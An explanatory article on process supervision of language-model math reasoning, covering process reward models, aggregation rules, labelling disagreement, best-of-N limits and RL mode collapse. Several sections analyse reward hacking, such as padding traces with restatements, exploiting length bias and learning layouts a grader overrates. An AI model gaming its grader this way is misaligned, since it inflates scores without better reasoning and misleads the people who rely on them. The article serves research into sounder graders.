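# Grading reasoning by its format versus its substance in process supervision

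## What process supervision grades, and how format differs from substance

Process supervision trains or selects AI models by scoring the steps of their written reasoning, not only the final answer. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models solving math problems, where a solution takes several lines and a reader can usually tell whether each line is correct. The grader may be a person but is more often another model. The grader can score reasoning by how it looks instead of whether it is correct. A derivation in familiar textbook style may then score well despite an error, and a correct derivation that uses an unusual method may score badly.

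### Traces, steps and rewards

A model asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99 will typically write a few lines before it answers: the numbers form an arithmetic series; there are 50 of them, and they average 50; 50 times 50 is 2500. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. A step is one graded unit of the trace, and the trace's layout determines where each step begins and ends before any grading takes place. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted each new line as a step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split traces at blank lines.

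An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For the sum above, a trace earns the reward if its answer is 2500, whatever its steps contain, and not otherwise. A program can check this by comparing two numbers. Grading steps takes far more work. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

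Process supervision grades the steps because a right answer can rest on unsound reasoning. In one problem that Uesato and colleagues tested, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet of rowing. The model converted this to 0.2 litres per second (it should be per foot), calculated 80 times 0.2 as 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer, which is correct. An outcome reward would give that solution full marks. Across their grade-school problems, the best model they trained only on final answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of its correct solutions, against 3.8% for their best process-based method, though the two approaches got similar numbers of answers right. These percentages are rough. The 12.4% could be anything from 2.1%, if both raters had to find a fault, to 22.8%, if only one did.

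Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind that matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions by three frontier models to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer itself failed in only two. One of these two addressed whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers one of its resonance frequencies; the model argued from the amplitude, a different quantity, and got the direction right by chance. The other 22 solutions had errors in abandoned or repaired lines of attack, errors in side remarks, or slips too small to alter the result. The case for grading the reasoning is simpler with proofs because, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out, they often have no final number to check.

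### From step scores to a trace score

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to score each step of a trace. To score step i it takes as input the question q and all the steps so far, and it returns a number, usually between 0 and 1:

r_i = PRM(q, s_1, …, s_i)

Zhang and colleagues built their PRM from an ordinary language model. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number, and read that number at the end of each step. Other PRMs write a critique of each step before scoring it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative and those that only output a score discriminative.

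A PRM learns from labelled steps, and the labels come from three sources, which can disagree about the same step. People can mark each step right or wrong. Monte Carlo labelling has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and the label records how often those completions reach the right answer. A second language model can also judge the steps as a person would.

A label can cover more than a single step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole trace up to a given point, on the grounds that once an error has occurred, later steps inherit it and it is no longer clear what their own correctness would mean. Suppose a model sums the odd numbers up to 99 but counts 49 of them instead of 50. The arithmetic in its next line, 49 × 50 = 2450, is correct, but the answer is wrong because it relies on the miscount.

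This matters because someone has to combine the step scores into one score for the trace. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation, and the choice of rule has effects that are easy to miss. Suppose the miscounted sum has three steps, and a PRM that scores each step more or less in isolation gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Now suppose the model adds three harmless restatements somewhere before the last line, and each of them also scores 0.9.

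| Aggregation rule | Three steps | With three restatements added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Taking the minimum step score follows the idea in the title of Jia and colleagues' paper that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every link is. Lightman and colleagues used the product for a similar reason, treating it as the probability that every step is correct. They noticed that it slightly penalizes solutions with more steps, although in their experiments it did about as well as the minimum (78.2% of problems solved against 77.6%). *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) lists the mean as a standard option alongside the minimum and the last score. The mean favors longer solutions whenever the padding scores above the average. A trace's length can therefore raise or lower its score even if the PRM has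 judged every step correctly.

Taking the last score makes sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, even though it discards the one low score in this example. Each score from such a PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on, so the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs of this kind, and the minimum or product for PRMs whose labels came from people or a judge. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last score the best of three rules, but acknowledges that a PRM used this way works in effect as an outcome model. Taking the minimum doesn't reliably prevent this. For four publicly available PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the step containing the answer often determined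 the solution's overall score.

The score of a trace or a step has three main uses. In best-of-N selection, a model samples N solutions and the one the grader scores highest becomes the output. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem. In guided search, the grader's scores determine which steps to keep while the solution is still being written. Uesato and colleagues, for example, sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the model gave an answer or had written 15 steps. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training changes the model to earn more of it. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model this way, using a second model's grade for the whole proof as the reward. The model being trained or guided by the grader is called the policy.

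The harm from a grading error depends on how the grade is used. In best-of-N selection, the worst outcome is a bad choice among solutions that already exist. Reinforcement learning, however, trains the policy to produce more of whatever the grader overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

### Two tests for a grader

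The substance of a step is whether it is true, follows from what comes before it, and has enough justification. Format is everything about the step that could change without changing its substance: wording, length, layout, the language it is written in, and the order of steps where the argument allows more than one order.

These definitions lead to two tests. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) states them in terms of R′ − R, where R is a trace's score before an edit and R′ is its score after. This difference should be close to zero if the edit changes only format, and well below zero if it breaks the substance, such as by adding a false assumption or attaching the solution to a different question.

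A grader has to pass both tests. One that gave every trace 0.7 would pass the first, and one that marked down anything unfamiliar might do well on the second, since broken reasoning often reads oddly. The tests also work only if the experimenter has correctly sorted the edits into format and substance, which is harder than it sounds. *EST-PRM* (2026) describes an edit called step inflation, which inserts redundant restatements or verification steps without changing the final answer. A restatement is surely a change of format, but a verification step is one only if it verifies nothing new. If it closes a gap in the argument, it improves the trace, and a good grader's score should reflect that.

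A grader can give a high score to an invalid step or solution (false credit) or a low score to a valid one (false penalty). The more usual names, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" for a faulty solution that passes, whereas Jia and colleagues treat the presence of an error as the positive case, which would reverse the meaning.

### Four derivations of one sum

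The sum 1 + 3 + … + 99 is a small example that shows both failures at once. Here are four ways a model might arrive at an answer.

- **A.** The series has 50 terms, the first 1 and the last 99. The standard formula gives 50 × (1 + 99)/2 = 2500.
- **B.** The k-th odd number is k² − (k − 1)². Written out, the sum is (1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (50² − 49²). Everything cancels except 50², which is 2500.
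- **C.** The series has 49 terms, the first 1 and the last 99. The standard formula gives 49 × (1 + 99)/2 = 2450.
- **D.** Half of 4950, plus 25, is 2500.

One grader might have learned only what solutions to such problems usually look like, while another checks whether each line is true and follows from the lines before it.

| Derivation | Outcome reward | Grader of format | Grader of substance |
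|---|---|---|---|
| A: formula, 50 terms | full | high | high |
| B: cancelling squares | full | low (false penalty) | high |
| C: formula, 49 terms | none | high (false credit) | low |
| D: half of 4950, plus 25 | full | low | disputed |

A doesn't distinguish the two graders, because both rate it highly. C differs from A only in one count and the arithmetic that depends on it, so a format grader has no basis for preferring either. B is the reverse case, sound and complete but not what most people would write. A grader that compares answers with a reference solution is especially likely to misjudge B, and people can make the same mistake. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions, for fear of biasing them towards one path. Uesato and colleagues did show their annotators a reference solution.

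D is true and can be justified. The numbers from 1 to 99 add up to 4950, and the odd ones exceed the even ones by 50, so the odd numbers add up to half of 4950 plus half of 50, or 2475 + 25. But D includes none of this reasoning. The 25 might come from that argument, or from subtracting 2475 from an answer the model already had.

Careful graders can disagree about D. Under the annotation rules of Yeadon and colleagues, a plausible claim does not count as false merely because its justification is incomplete, so D would probably pass. Shao and colleagues grade proofs on a scale where 1 requires a clear justification of every step, 0.5 covers sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 is for fatal errors or critical gaps. D gets 0.5 at best on this scale, and a strict grader might call the missing reason a critical gap and give it 0. The disagreement is over whether a step should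 be scored on whether it is true or on whether it shows why it is true. The more lenient view perhaps suits physics solutions with a checkable answer, but it is hard to see how one could adopt it for a proof, where the justification is the whole point.

D's score is also hard for experimenters to interpret. A low score could come from a strict grader of substance, because the 25 is unexplained, or from a grader of format, because D is unlike any solution it has seen. Adding the missing reason doesn't show which kind of grader it is, because the repaired version is also longer and looks more like an ordinary solution. Experimenters would have to compare it with a version of D that has the same amount of added text but no added reason, and see whether the grader scores the two versions differently.

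## What step labels can and cannot teach a grader: the theory

The same training data can produce a grader that judges substance or one that judges format. Training adjusts a PRM until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A label records only whether a step was right, not why. If the valid steps in the data share a style that the invalid ones lack, a PRM can match the labels by recognizing the style.

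### Two graders that fit the same labels

PRM training usually measures the mismatch with the cross-entropy loss. For a step with score r and label y (1 for valid, 0 for invalid), the loss is

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

and training lowers its average over all the steps. Nothing enters this formula except the score and the label. Suppose every valid step in a training set has a textbook style and every invalid one is clumsy. A PRM that checks validity and a PRM that recognizes textbook style then give every training step the same score and have the same loss. More data of the same kind won't separate them. They differ only on steps like those of derivation B, the sound but unusual sum by cancelling squares, and derivation C, the textbook formula with a miscount. Which PRM emerges depends on the network, its earlier training and how easy each pattern is to learn. Style is probably easier,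 since it is visible on the surface, whereas checking a step may mean redoing the algebra.

Real data contains steps whose style and validity disagree, but these exceptions may do little to make a PRM learn validity. Suppose half the steps are valid, and style and validity disagree for 2% of the steps in each half. A PRM that scores everything 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it instead gives 0.98 to steps in a familiar style and 0.02 to the rest, its loss falls to 0.10. A perfect check of validity would bring the loss to zero. Style therefore provides 86% of the possible improvement, and the rest depends on one step in fifty. A large PRM might learn to check validity from those exceptions, or it might just memorize them. If the labellers also mislabel 2% of steps, the real exceptions are no more common than the mistakes.

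A PRM's scores also depend on the mix of labels in its training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a faulty solution can contain many sound steps. When a PRM has no information about whether a step is valid, the score that minimizes its expected loss is the overall share of valid steps, here about 0.73. Every error it can't detect therefore passes a threshold of 0.5. That score is a fair estimate as long as the steps resemble the training data, but it is too high when a search or a policy produces a larger share of undetectable errors than the data contained.

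In the cases so far, the labels were mostly right. But if labellers approve wordy steps more readily than terse ones, the PRM that best fits their labels will reward wordiness, and more data will only make it reproduce their preference more exactly.

### Length as a second path to the score

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, take it as a premise that training labels carry such a bias towards wordiness. They describe its effect with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. A step S determines both its own length L and its logical correctness C, and both of these influence the PRM's score P:

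S → C → P

S → L → P

A fifth variable, N, stands for other influences on the score, such as fluency. Ideally the score would depend only on correctness. The effect of length is the change in score when length varies while correctness stays at a reference value. Subtracting this effect from the total leaves the effects of correctness and N.

The subtraction can be illustrated with a hypothetical PRM that gives 0.9 to a long valid step, 0.7 to a short valid one, 0.5 to a long invalid one and 0.2 to a short invalid one. The long valid step scores 0.7 higher than the short invalid one. If "invalid" is the reference value, length accounts for 0.3 of this difference and correctness for 0.4. But among valid steps, length adds only 0.2. The split depends on the reference value unless length adds the same amount to valid and invalid steps.

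Ordinary data can't separate the effect of a step's correctness from the effect of its length because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the same step with its correctness removed and its length unchanged. Rewriting a step at greater length while keeping its meaning is easier. When they did this and scored the steps again, the longer versions tended to score higher.

The graph has no arrow between length and correctness, though the paper acknowledges that the two may be related, since very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. For example, adding the missing reason for the 25 in derivation D would make the solution both longer and better justified. A correction that removed everything associated with length would also remove some of the credit for that reason.

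### Padding a trace

A trace can also grow by gaining steps, and then the aggregation rule matters. *EST-PRM* includes a short theorem about the mean. Take k steps with an average score of r, and insert m restatements with an average score of t. The new mean is (kr + mt)/(k + m), so the score changes by

m/(k + m) × (t − r)

Adding six restatements that average 0.95 to six steps that average 0.70 raises the trace's score by 6/12 × 0.25 = 0.125, from 0.70 to 0.825, without improving its reasoning. More padding would bring the score closer to 0.95 but never past it. Restatements that score below the original average lower the trace's score.

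The proof keeps the scores of the original steps fixed. A real PRM scores each step using everything before it, so an inserted restatement can change the scores of later steps. If the original steps' average moved from r to r′, the total change would gain a second term, k/(k + m) × (r′ − r). In the example, a drop in that average from 0.70 to 0.45 would exactly cancel the benefit of padding.

If a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding restatements can't raise it as long as the original scores stay fixed, because adding numbers to a list can't raise its minimum. A policy could still raise the score by lengthening its weakest step, and the length bias in *CoLD* did appear under minimum aggregation. It could also leave out the blank line between a weak step and a strong one, so that the PRM gives both a single score.

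The product has the opposite weakness to the mean and favors shorter traces. Deleting a step that scored 0.8 raises the product by a quarter, even if the argument needed that step. The geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product for a trace of k steps, corrects for the number of steps. But its logarithm is the ordinary mean of the logarithms of the scores, so the theorem about padding applies again, and restatements raise the geometric mean whenever their own geometric mean is higher than that of the original steps.

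*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the choice between these two rules, the product and the geometric mean, matters. The experiment deleted a step from one solution, put the edited version into a pool of 32 candidates, and checked whether the selected solution changed. Across seven graders and two sets of math problems, it changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product. The difference had the same sign in all 14 combinations of grader and problem set and was statistically significant in 11. The geometric mean was more stable but did not solve more problems, at least for the one grader whose accuracy the paper compares in detail. On unedited pools, each rule solved 447 of 500 grade-school problems with that grader. On 500 harder problems, the product solved 372 and the geometric mean 369.

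The choice of rule is therefore partly a matter of principle. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports a slight advantage for the mean in its experiments but uses the minimum because of the weakest-link principle.

### Score changes unrelated to correctness

Some edits leave the average score almost where it was but still make the scores less useful. The second theorem in *EST-PRM* covers an edit, such as a harmless reordering of steps, that raises some traces' scores and lowers others' regardless of whether they are correct. Let S be the original score, Y the correctness of the trace, and η the change, so that the new score is S + η. If η is uncorrelated with both S and Y, the covariance between score and correctness stays the same while the spread of the scores grows. The correlation then becomes

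ρ(S + η, Y) = ρ(S, Y) × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where σ_S and σ_η are the standard deviations of the original score and the change. With a correlation of 0.40 and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.15, the new standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.0225) = 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.40 × 0.20/0.25 = 0.32. An experimenter who compared only average scores before and after the edit would see nothing wrong.

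Both assumptions can fail. A trace that scores 0.98 can fall much further than it can rise, so η depends on S near the ends of the scale. The assumption about correctness matters more, because a grader that penalizes unusual reasoning may lower the scores of correct traces more than those of incorrect ones. Suppose half the traces are correct, the edit lowers their scores by an average of 0.04 more than those of the incorrect traces, and the spread of the scores is unchanged. The covariance then drops by a quarter, and the correlation falls to 0.24 instead of 0.32.

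Calling a PRM's reaction to layout "noise" can also mislead. The reaction carries no information about correctness, but it is consistent. A PRM that outputs only a score will normally give the same text the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores does not reduce the error as it would for random errors. A policy in training can therefore learn to produce the layout that scores best.

### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

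Selection has a similar problem, because drawing more samples doesn't make the grader any more accurate. Agrawal and colleagues simplify the grader to a pass-or-fail test. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and a the false-credit rate, the share of incorrect solutions that pass. Best-of-N selection then amounts to choosing at random among the solutions that pass. With enough samples at least one will almost certainly pass, so the accuracy approaches the share of passing solutions that are correct. If every correct solution passes, that share is

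p / (p + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.2 and a = 0.3, a batch of 100 solutions contains 20 correct ones, all of which pass, and 80 incorrect ones, of which 24 pass. The limit is 20/44, or about 0.45, and more samples will not raise it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had made the same argument about computer programs checked by unit tests. They modelled a small language model that wrote correct programs 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, with tests that passed a quarter of its incorrect programs. Under the formula, the ceiling is 0.96 for the easy tasks and 0.37 for the hard ones, where people have the most reason to draw extra samples. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatically measured and manually checked accuracy persisted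 as N grew, as one would expect if such a ceiling exists.

Agrawal and colleagues also claim that false penalties merely slow the search. Their proof sets the false-credit rate to zero. Every solution that passes is then correct, so a grader that rejects most correct solutions only makes the search longer. But few graders have a false-credit rate of zero, and the theorem doesn't cover both errors at once. The following extension is a separate derivation, although it needs only the expression for precision in the paper's appendix. If b is the false-penalty rate, the share of correct solutions that fail, the limit becomes

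p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

At b = 0.5, only 10 of the 20 correct solutions pass, along with the same 24 incorrect ones, so the limit falls from 0.45 to 10/34, or about 0.29. At b = 0.8, it is 4/28, or about 0.14, which is worse than picking a solution at random. The limit is worse than random whenever 1 − b is smaller than a, meaning the grader passes a larger share of the incorrect solutions than of the correct ones.

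Selection multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by (1 − b)/a, where a is the false-credit rate and b is the false-penalty rate. The advice to concentrate on false credit is sound when following it raises this ratio. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, Agrawal and colleagues' training method cut a PRM's false-credit rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised its false-penalty rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.85, so the trade looks worthwhile, though these rates are for single steps and the theorem concerns whole solutions. The same trade would look worse for a grader that already rejected half of all correct solutions.

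A single false-penalty rate also does not show how the errors are distributed across problems. Suppose a grader passes every correct solution on half the problems and rejects every correct solution on the other half, perhaps because the only valid routes there are unfamiliar to it. Its average false-penalty rate is 0.5. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.3 as before, the accuracy of selection approaches 0.45 on the first half and zero on the second. The average is 0.23, instead of the 0.29 expected if the errors were spread evenly. Even with no false credit, selection never improves accuracy on the second half, because no solution passes and the choice remains random. Stroebl and colleagues, who also consider false penalties the lesser problem, concede that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem but find it unclear whether this happens in practice. It is much more likely if the grader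 responds to format, because its errors then depend on the route, and it rejects each new sample that takes the same route.

Most PRMs output a graded score rather than a verdict, so the ceiling is only approximate for them. As N grows, selection depends increasingly on the few highest-scoring solutions. Accuracy eventually approaches zero if polished but invalid solutions sometimes reach 0.99 while valid ones never exceed 0.97, and it approaches one if only valid solutions reach the highest scores.

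### From a score gap to a lost method

Reinforcement learning changes how often the policy attempts each route. Training commonly maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, λ × KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The KL coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what a policy that solved this problem perfectly would do. It would multiply the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/λ) and rescale the results to add up to one. The rescaling cancels when one compares two outputs:

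final odds = starting odds × exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ)

Suppose a problem has two valid routes, a familiar one that the policy uses five times as often and an unusual one. The grader scores them 0.9 and 0.4, and λ is 0.1. The exponent is (0.9 − 0.4)/0.1 = 5, so the odds favoring the familiar route grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 5 to 1 to about 740 to 1. The unusual route is also valid, but its share falls from one in six to roughly one in 740.

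If the two routes had received equal scores, the odds would have stayed at 5 to 1. A grader that judged substance perfectly would therefore preserve the unusual route without making it more common relative to the familiar one. To make the two routes equally likely, the grader would have to score the unusual one higher by λ log 5, or 0.16.

A coefficient of 0.1 is also mild compared with 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. At 0.001, a score gap of just 0.005 produces the same 740 to 1 ratio. A grader could easily favor one layout over another by that much without anyone noticing it in the scores. These figures describe the end point of perfect optimization, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

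The odds depend only on the difference between the two scores, so lowering a valid step's score by 0.5 has the same effect as raising an invalid alternative's score by 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for single steps and use it to warn about false credit, but nothing in the formula implies that false penalties are less harmful in training.

Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty protects against collapse onto a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option available to the starting model keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence makes the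 penalty gentler, but a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) still limits the unusual route in this example to 3.3% of the probability.

The proof that no option disappears is correct but of little practical help, because a policy can only learn from routes it samples. At odds of 740 to 1 against the unusual route, a batch of 16 attempts includes it about 2% of the time. With λ at 0.001 and the original gap of 0.5, the odds against it would exceed 10²⁰⁰ to 1.

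## How far people and models disagree about which steps are correct

Research groups have defined a "right" step differently. The calculations so far ignored this by treating every step as simply right or wrong and every bad label as a slip. When two labels for the same step conflict, one labeller may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a miscount. Both may have checked the step properly but required different amounts of justification, as with derivation D ("half of 4950, plus 25, is 2500"). Or the instructions may not cover the case, so each labeller has to guess.

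### Two sets of rules for human labellers

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. In the training data, every step before the mistake was labelled "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect". Under this rule, a step can be correct without giving a reason or making progress. A redundant restatement is labelled correct, and so is derivation D, because it is true and nothing in it needs undoing. The line 49 × 50 = 2450 in the miscounted sum is labelled incorrect because it comes after the miscount.

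For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues used three labels. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computations in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Everything else was negative. A restatement is therefore neutral, while a true result that takes a page of algebra to confirm can be negative. The rule is less clear about D because it refers only to computations. D's arithmetic takes seconds to check, but the reason for the 25 takes longer.

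The same paper describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones or poor suggestions that are technically valid. The two descriptions don't cover the same steps, because a harmless restatement is not ambiguous and a misleading step is hardly reasonable. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left open whether neutral should count as a pass, but counting it as a pass worked best in their tests.

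The two datasets also differ in what happens after an error. In the first phase of PRM800K, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers could write a replacement when every suggested step was bad and continue the solution from there. Many solutions then had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. For the rest of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no label, whereas Uesato and colleagues marked them all incorrect.

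PRM800K's labellers saw an atypical sample of solutions. In the second phase, most of the solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM. The labellers also had the correct answer, so they usually knew that a solution contained an error and had to find it. Judging a solution without knowing whether its answer is correct is a different and probably harder task.

### How often people agree

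To work on the second phase of PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The test already allowed for some difference of opinion, because the researchers had marked which steps one could reasonably call incorrect.

In Uesato and colleagues' study, both raters found a fault in only 2.1% of the correct-answer solutions from the model with the 12.4% fault rate. Two raters who each flagged 12.4% of the solutions at random would both flag about 1.5%, so the real raters agreed only slightly more often than chance. For the model with the fewest faults, the two raters together flagged 6.8% of the solutions but never flagged the same one. Agreement was better for the model with the most faults, where both raters flagged 7.9% of the solutions, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. Solutions with correct answers are a hard test of agreement because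 a blatant error usually leads to a wrong answer. But they are also the solutions for which process supervision is supposed to add something that an outcome reward can't.

Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their training data by dropping annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had called ambiguous. The remaining labels are more consistent, but some of the dropped annotators may have been carefully applying a different standard.

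Newer benchmarks use more annotators per solution. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions, each labeled with its first faulty step or as having none. Three annotators had to agree on each label, and if the first three did not, the researchers brought in a fourth and a fifth. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, the annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to the easiest problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, also used three annotators to find the first faulty step. Its researchers discarded about 15% of all samples, and one of the three annotators dissented in 7.9% to 28.0% of the remaining solutions, depending on the field.

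Requiring agreement removes many mistakes, but it also removes steps that competent people judge differently. A solution like derivation D is unlikely to survive if three annotators have to reach the same verdict on it. A high score on such a benchmark therefore shows that a grader handles the clear cases well, and reveals little about contested ones. (Experts also disagree about whole proofs, where a grader has even more choices to make.)

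### What Monte Carlo labels measure

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with sampled completions. In the usual version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from each step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. The researchers discard all steps after the first 0.

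Validity appears nowhere in this procedure. If a completer reaches the right answer from a given step with probability c, the soft label averages c, and the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − c)⁸

If a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 20% of the time, the step will get a hard label of "correct" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If a step is right but unfamiliar, and the completer uses it successfully only 5% of the time, the step will get a hard label of "incorrect" with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

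Derivation D passes easily because it already states 2500, so the completer only has to repeat it. The opening of derivation B writes the k-th odd number as k² − (k − 1)², and it passes only if the completer finds a way to use this expression.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, give an example of a model recovering from a wrong step. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The given steps wrongly factor 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer uses those factors and gets a wrong answer. A stronger one finds that they don't lead to whole numbers, tries 19 × 7 instead and reaches the correct answer, 205. So the same wrong step is labelled correct or incorrect depending on which model completes the solution.

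Estimates of how often completer labels disagree with human labels vary. On solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, Wang and colleagues found that labels from a weak completer matched the human ones 78.2% of the time, and labels from a strong completer 83.4%. Calling every step correct would match about 73% of the labels in PRM800K as a whole, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested seven completers on another part of PRM800K and found only 61.0% to 66.5% agreement. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a math model with 1.5 billion. When a judge model discounted completions that had explicitly corrected the step being labeled, agreement rose to at most 71%. The remaining conflicts could come from correct steps that the completer failed to use,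 from corrections that the judge missed, or from errors in the human labels.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, reports a much lower error rate. People corrected 46 of 450 Monte Carlo labels, or 10.2%. However, they were reviewing existing labels, and reviewers tend to let a plausible label stand.

### Training on each kind of label

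Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench. A PRM's score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of faulty solutions in which it locates the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The table also shows both rates for Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and the accuracy of best-of-8 selection on seven other sets of problems.

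| Source of labels | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (860,000 solutions) | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (same solutions) | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (264,000 samples from PRM800K) | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems. On grade-school problems, it accepted 91.2% of the correct solutions and had the best score of the three. This would be expected if the labels depend on the completer, which rarely fails on easy problems but often fails on hard ones even when the steps so far are right. Monte Carlo labels don't always lead to false penalties, though. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an older Monte Carlo dataset, accepted 95.0% of the correct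 Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

The fairest comparison is between the Monte Carlo and judge labels, which cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, so their advantage could come partly from the data. ProcessBench's labels also come from people, which may favor a PRM trained on human judgments.

The order reverses in best-of-8 selection, although the differences are small and choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, better than all three PRMs. Best-of-8 accuracy depends only on the final answer, and Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. A developer who evaluated PRMs only by selection would therefore prefer the labels that are worst at locating errors.

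One remedy is to keep only the labels on which two methods agree. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In *Athena*, 94.1% of the labels on which the weak and strong completers agreed matched human labels. But the two completers disagree about a correct step if only the strong one can build on it, so this kind of filter probably removes unfamiliar reasoning more often than routine algebra.

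### What a judge is told

Judge models apply whatever standard their prompt describes, and small changes to the prompt can matter a great deal. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, from law to physics. Their prompt defined good, acceptable and bad steps and included the correct answer. They then checked solutions to 30 questions by hand, and agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted.

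When the researchers removed both the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on solutions that had originally passed, but only from 70% to 62% on those originally faulted. The sample was small, with one passed solution per question, but a drop from 25 of 30 solutions to two is too large to be an accident. The obvious explanation is that the judge became much stricter without the correct answer. That may not be the whole explanation, because a judge that rejected everything should still have agreed with the researchers on the five solutions they had also rejected, unless agreement required naming the same step. Because the definitions and the answer were removed together, it is also impossible to tell which mattered more.

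If the answer mattered most, the labels may reflect less checking of the reasoning than they appear to. A judge that knows the answer can pass a solution because it ends correctly and look for an error only when it doesn't. The high agreement rate doesn't rule this out, because the people checking the labels could also see how each solution ended.

Grading instructions can also contradict themselves. Under the VersaPRM prompt, a good step can head in the wrong direction if the approach is logical, but a step that leads to a dead end is bad. Two judges could follow this prompt faithfully and disagree about every logical attempt that fails. The prompt is clearer about poorly explained steps, which are bad if the explanation makes them hard to confirm, even if they are true.

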